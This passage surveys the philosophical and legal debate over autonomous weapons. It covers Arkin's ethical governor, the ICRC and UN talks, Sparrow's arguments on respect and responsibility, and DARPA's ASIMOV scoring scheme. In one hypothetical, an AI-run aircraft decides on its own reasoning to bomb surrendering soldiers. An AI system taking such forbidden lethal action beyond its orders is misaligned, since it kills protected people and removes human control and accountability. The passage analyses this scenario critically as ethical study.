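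Some of these exceptions resemble Arkin's narrow missions, and both men put the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons. Arkin would accept a good enough record of protecting civilians as proof, but Wallach thinks a robot with such a record would still be making a decision that belongs to a moral agent. Any exception would depart from that principle.

### Limits on the people who use the weapons

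In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, such as a requirement that no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off.

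These limits resemble Arkin's, but they are duties on the humans who use the weapon. A commander who restricts a weapon to one valley for two hours does not need the weapon to recognise when it has left its proper situation, because a position check and a timer can stop it. A short time limit also makes it less likely that an outpost will become a hospital during the mission, though this could still happen. The prohibition on targeting people would exclude all three of Arkin's example missions, because robots that clear rooms, hunt snipers or guard a border against intruders are weapons for use against people.

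Similar limits have appeared in UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In a 2023 report, the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. The report was not a treaty, and states continued to disagree about whether to make such rules binding.

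They met again from 16 November 2026 to discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Farge reported that about 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

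The talks ended early on 21 November, with the states agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but leaving open whether it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a stronger text. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in the 1990s, after the convention's parties failed to agree on one. Wallach counted 162 countries committed to the resulting treaty, though not the United States, Russia or China.

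## The dispute over whether following rules is enough, 2007 to 2026

Since 2007, critics have denied that obedience to rules can replace the judgement of a moral agent. Their objection applies even if states agree on all these limits, armies keep to them, the robot identifies everyone correctly, and its governor applies every constraint as the engineers intended. They argue that it would still be wrong to let such a robot kill people, or that it would still break the law in cases its rules did not fit.

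### Judgement that no rule contains

Peter Asaro is a philosopher and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). He argues that the laws of war call for human judgement and that nobody can turn proportionality into a formula.

The difficulty goes beyond the missing number for "excessive" harm. Sparrow (2016) explains in *Robots and respect* that the number of civilian deaths an attack may lawfully risk depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether the army could attack it in another way or later, and whether it could reach the same goal without the attack. Destroying a bridge might be very useful the day before an enemy column reaches it but useless the day after. To tell the difference, a robot would need to understand both sides' plans, and Sparrow found it hard to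 imagine a computer doing so without human-level intelligence.

Getting weapons to fight lawfully looks less difficult than it did in 2014. That year, a commission concluded that nobody could program them to do so on the ground. Its chair now asks, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, whether advanced AI could learn to apply moral constraints.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, extended the point from law to morality in general. They thought most philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons were weak, and offered two of their own. One is that moral judgement cannot be codified in a list of rules that would give someone who lacks judgement the right answer in every case. A machine that can only follow rules will therefore sometimes act wrongly where a person of good judgement would not.

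Bounded morality is the obvious reply to the objection that following rules is not enough. Arkin needs rules only for the cases that can arise on a particular mission, and people can make the judgements beforehand. In the simulated attack on a convoy, humans had set the target's importance and the permitted damage before the aircraft took off. Armies already do something similar with cruise missiles. An officer weighs the likely harm before launch, and the missile does not recalculate it in flight. This works as long as the facts behind the officer's judgement don't change. A town may surrender within hours, so keeping the mission short can matter more than keeping the area small.

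Some designers want the robot to call a human operator when its rules do not settle a case. Sparrow objects that recognising a hard moral question takes as much moral understanding as answering it. He overstates this, because a robot can detect that it has left its zone, or that a scene resembles nothing in its tests, without understanding ethics. His objection does hold for scenes that look familiar but mean something new, such as soldiers walking towards the robot to surrender.

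In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard partly defends Arkin. He agrees that a robot need only do better than the average soldier, and thinks that even simple rules could prevent some disasters. In October 2015, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a robot of Arkin's design would have held fire, because its rules would include the coordinates of protected buildings and a ban on attacking anything that displays a red cross. His argument assumes that someone had loaded the right coordinates or that the robot could detect the emblem.

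Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that this limits where Arkin's robots could work. To let them work in more settings, he would add neural networks, which learn from examples, and train them until they formed moral habits, much as children do. Arkin objects that such a robot could not show how it reached a decision, and that its operators could not reliably predict its actions. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and often invent their justifications afterwards. However, a soldier who does this can still be tried for the act, unlike a robot.

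### Lawful killing without reasons

The other objection from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. They think that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine has no reasons. They compare the robot to a racist who joins the army in a just war to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. Even if he shoots only lawful targets, there seems to be something wrong with sending him. The robot would feel no hatred, but it would not care about justice either. Narrowing the mission cannot answer this objection, because the robot would lack reasons in an empty desert as much as in a city.

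*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, offers a better answer, arguing that critics incoherently picture a robot that makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. If the robot is a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and sent it, but if it is a real agent, it could have reasons of its own.

Arkin can accept this answer, since he insists that the robot is not a moral agent, but the answer is incomplete. The officer who sends an aircraft after enemy convoys has a reason to destroy convoys. If the governor then permits an attack that kills a taxi driver parked nearby, no human has considered that driver's life in particular.

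### Sparrow's two rounds with Arkin

Sparrow divides the debate between Arkin and his critics into two rounds. In the first, he sides with the critics, who say robots cannot read the context of a battle. He adds that the governor rests on an impoverished idea of ethics as a set of clear rules, with a clear ranking to settle conflicts between them. In the second, he considers two stronger replies from Arkin's side.

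The first reply is to restrict the robot's domain. There are few civilians around submarines, and tanks and military aircraft have shapes and radar signatures that distinguish them from civilian vehicles. Sparrow concedes that in such settings robots might tell lawful targets from unlawful ones more reliably than people do, and that autonomous weapons are therefore not inherently indiscriminate.

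Sparrow's concession is about attacks on ships, vehicles and aircraft, so it does not cover Arkin's own examples, which all involve people on foot. Sparrow also points out that a smaller area does not make it easier to recognise a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight.

The second reply is that robots need only do better than soldiers. Sparrow answers that someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We can demand perfect compliance from soldiers because they are free to comply, even if few of them manage it. In his view, fielding a machine that will predictably break the law makes sense only if the number of deaths is all that matters. A commander might reply that the choice is often only about the number of deaths. Some soldiers will predictably break the law too, and if robots would kill two civilians where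 soldiers would kill three, saving the third is a strong reason to use robots.

### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow still wants to explain why it would be wrong to use a robot that attacks only lawful targets. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to people must express an attitude to them as persons. A soldier who takes aim has to ask whether the person is a combatant, and so acknowledges them as someone who might have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow thinks that when a robot selects the target, nobody gives the person who dies that acknowledgment.

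Sparrow recognizes the weakness in this argument. If the robot is a tool, the relation holds between its victims and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there either, and few people call that disrespectful in itself. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Shared customs partly determine what counts as desecrating a corpse, but desecration is still a grave wrong. He believes that most people already see sending a robot to kill as a sign of contempt for human life, and that this is enough to justify a ban.

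A majority in Arkin's own survey opposed lethal robots, which gives this some support. But this custom might fade if the weapons became common.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), who co-wrote the 2015 article, disagreed with Sparrow in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*. They argue that autonomous weapons are no different on this point from weapons that armies already accept. They add that if an army may send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is compatible with respect. This is the best reply to the objection, because it is hard to see how an extra civilian death could show more respect for anyone.

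In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow grants that context matters to whether a weapon is indiscriminate. An army can lay anti-personnel mines around a fixed installation, mark them and fence civilians out. Such a minefield is bounded morality in its simplest form, since the fence alone protects civilians. Sparrow therefore has to argue that a weapon is evil in itself, and that argument depends on convention.

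*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) points out that a soldier can also spare an enemy whom the law would let him kill. Arkin's governor has no step for such mercy. Commanders could write more restraint into the orders, but they would have to do so in advance, without knowing who would be spared.

### Who answers for the deaths

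Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The bombing is no mistake. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to put on trial:

- The designers built a machine to make its own choices, so they did not make this one.
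- The commanding officer ordered the mission but could not control what the machine decided.
- The machine made the choice, but it is hard to see how anyone could punish it.

On his account, a war is just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the deaths happened. If nobody is responsible, using the weapon is unethical.

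Arkin answers that a human always bears responsibility. His robot also differs from the aircraft in Sparrow's example, which forms its own beliefs and values and learns from experience. Sparrow wrote that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and a robot with fixed rules is more like those weapons than like the aircraft. By 2016 Sparrow suspected that his argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than some of the weapons then in development would have.

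Bounded morality addresses much of this objection, because it is easier to hold a commander responsible when the robot can do less that the commander did not foresee. Howard's moral learner would have better judgement, but its commander would be somewhat harder to hold responsible.

This leaves the deaths that nobody foresaw and nobody caused through carelessness. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. The victims' relatives would at least know who was responsible. But it seems unfair to punish a general for something he could not have prevented, and if he is not punished, signing gives him little reason to be careful. Better records would not be enough either, because traceability is not accountability, as *Responsibility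 in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) puts it. A log can show which rule allowed an attack without anyone having to answer for it.

A case from the war in Ukraine shows that a narrow task can make it clear who is responsible without keeping civilians safe. The New York Times reported in August 2026 that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubted that the drone was fully autonomous. It had the narrow task of seeking out propane tanks, and a person had chosen both that kind of target and the petrol station to send it to. That person is an obvious candidate for responsibility.

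### Orders, law and conscience

In 2011 the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, objected that a governor made of orders and law is not a conscience. A conscience can lead a soldier to oppose even a lawful order. The governor can block an order that breaks an encoded law, but it has no basis for criticising the law itself, and its obligations to fire come from the same commanders whose conduct a conscience might question.

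Critics made related arguments in 2026. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) criticises work on "responsible AI" for concentrating on legal compliance, though "not all that is lawful is necessarily ethical". She argues that responsibility means answering to other people as human beings, which a system that processes them as data cannot do.

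Arkin invited the objection, since his Army project set out to create an "artificial conscience". His argument does not depend on the robot having one, however. A speed limiter on a lorry saves lives without a conscience, and the driver can still choose to go more slowly. On this view, the governor prevents some crimes but leaves moral judgment to the people who give the orders.

Robots become a problem if they replace people who might refuse orders. Some soldiers will not fire on a crowd even if ordered to, but a robot will hold back only if the rules forbid the attack or no order requires it. A government that wanted the crowd dead might control both the rules and the orders. Arkin prefers robots that work alongside soldiers, which would keep some potential objectors present.

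### A moral question that no program can always answer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue against machine morality using a theorem about the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936. The theorem is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

In their story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. The software may be sound, or it may contain a trap that sends a train into a group of workers when a certain signal arrives. A robot must release her if the software is sound and detain her if it is not. The robot has the complete code, nothing happens by chance, and there is always a right answer. But no robot can find the right answer for every program she might deliver, even if she truthfully promises that the software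 always finishes quickly.

The proof turns any halting question into a question about the switch:

1. Take any program *B* and an input *y*.
2. Write switch software that accepts a signal of any length *n* and simulates the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*.
3. Have it send the train into the workers only if *B* stops within those steps.
4. If *B* eventually stops, a long enough signal will cause the disaster. If *B* never stops, no signal will.

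A robot that could always judge the switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In a military version, drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and must destroy a convoy if and only if terrorists have tampered with its code.

This result need not apply to a bounded mission, because the theorem concerns a robot that must judge every possible program. A robot guarding a strip of land need not judge any programs. Its governor only evaluates its own coded conditions, which are simple enough for a computer to settle every time. Englert and colleagues also allow that the impossible cases may be rare, and they make no claim about whether a human could do better. Arkin asks only that robots improve on soldiers, so a limit that might apply to both does not refute him.

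The theorem matters more to weapons inspectors, because no single test can determine, for every weapon's software, whether it will ever break a rule. Englert and colleagues recommended that makers supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. This avoids the problem because engineers can choose to write programs they can prove correct. Such a proof could establish that the governor never passes an attack that an active prohibition forbids, but not that a building marked as a warehouse isn't a hospital. Englert and colleagues also feared that governments would misuse the theorem to excuse a robot's war crime as a mathematically unavoidable exception.

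### From rules to scores

Howard wants states to test autonomous weapons in realistic scenarios, with a standard that depends on the task. Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, needs to tell battle tanks from passenger vehicles within a set area, while a robot sentry at a checkpoint would need to make far finer distinctions. In a recent paper with Alan Wagner of Penn State and two employees of the arms company Lockheed Martin, Arkin proposes a way to score such tests.

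DARPA paid for the work through its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The paper is undated, but it was probably written after fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, because its contract number contains the code for that year.

Arkin and colleagues call their scores autonomy readiness levels. Each combines a number for legality with optional letters for ethics beyond the law:

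| Part of the score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
| Above 1 | The weapon improves on that minimum |
| A | It deliberately reduces civilian harm |
| B | It upholds military honour |
| C | It offers some assurance about the justice of going to war |
| D | It can reason about context to help soldiers with difficult choices |

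A weapon would receive such a score for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. Evaluators would start from the claim that the weapon acts ethically and divide it into smaller claims until they could support each one directly with evidence. They would also simulate many variants of a mission, again using the example of the convoy near the hospital. The final score depends on the difficulty of the mission, the weapon's design and testing record, and its behaviour in the simulations. Arkin and colleagues give no test results and no formula for combining these three factors, and they do not specify what the improvement above 1 measures.

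The paper does not use the phrase "bounded morality", but its scores develop the idea. Each score applies to a weapon in a particular use, so the same weapon might score 1 in open desert and 0 in a town. The scores would give a commander evidence about where the weapon behaves acceptably, which Arkin called for in his 2015 definition without saying how to get it. The evidence would still cover only the kinds of variation that someone had thought to simulate.

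The letters are an admission that following legal rules is not enough. Arkin had partly accepted this by 2009, when he built a search for less harmful attacks into his governor. Trying to reduce harm now earns only an optional letter, so a weapon could score 1 without it. This also blurs the line between law and ethics, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm. The paper lists an attack's effect on the population after the war among its ethical concerns, but none of its sample letters stands for it.

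Camosy (2026), in *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, rejects ASIMOV's approach altogether. He argues that just war theory requires a human to judge how to respect civilians' immunity and how much force is proportionate. Arkin's scheme leaves some of that judgement to people, since a lawyer defines the legal minimum and a commander decides whether to use the weapon. But they judge types of situation, before the mission starts. The commander could learn from a good score how the weapon had treated taxis in simulation, but the software would still make the decision about a real taxi.
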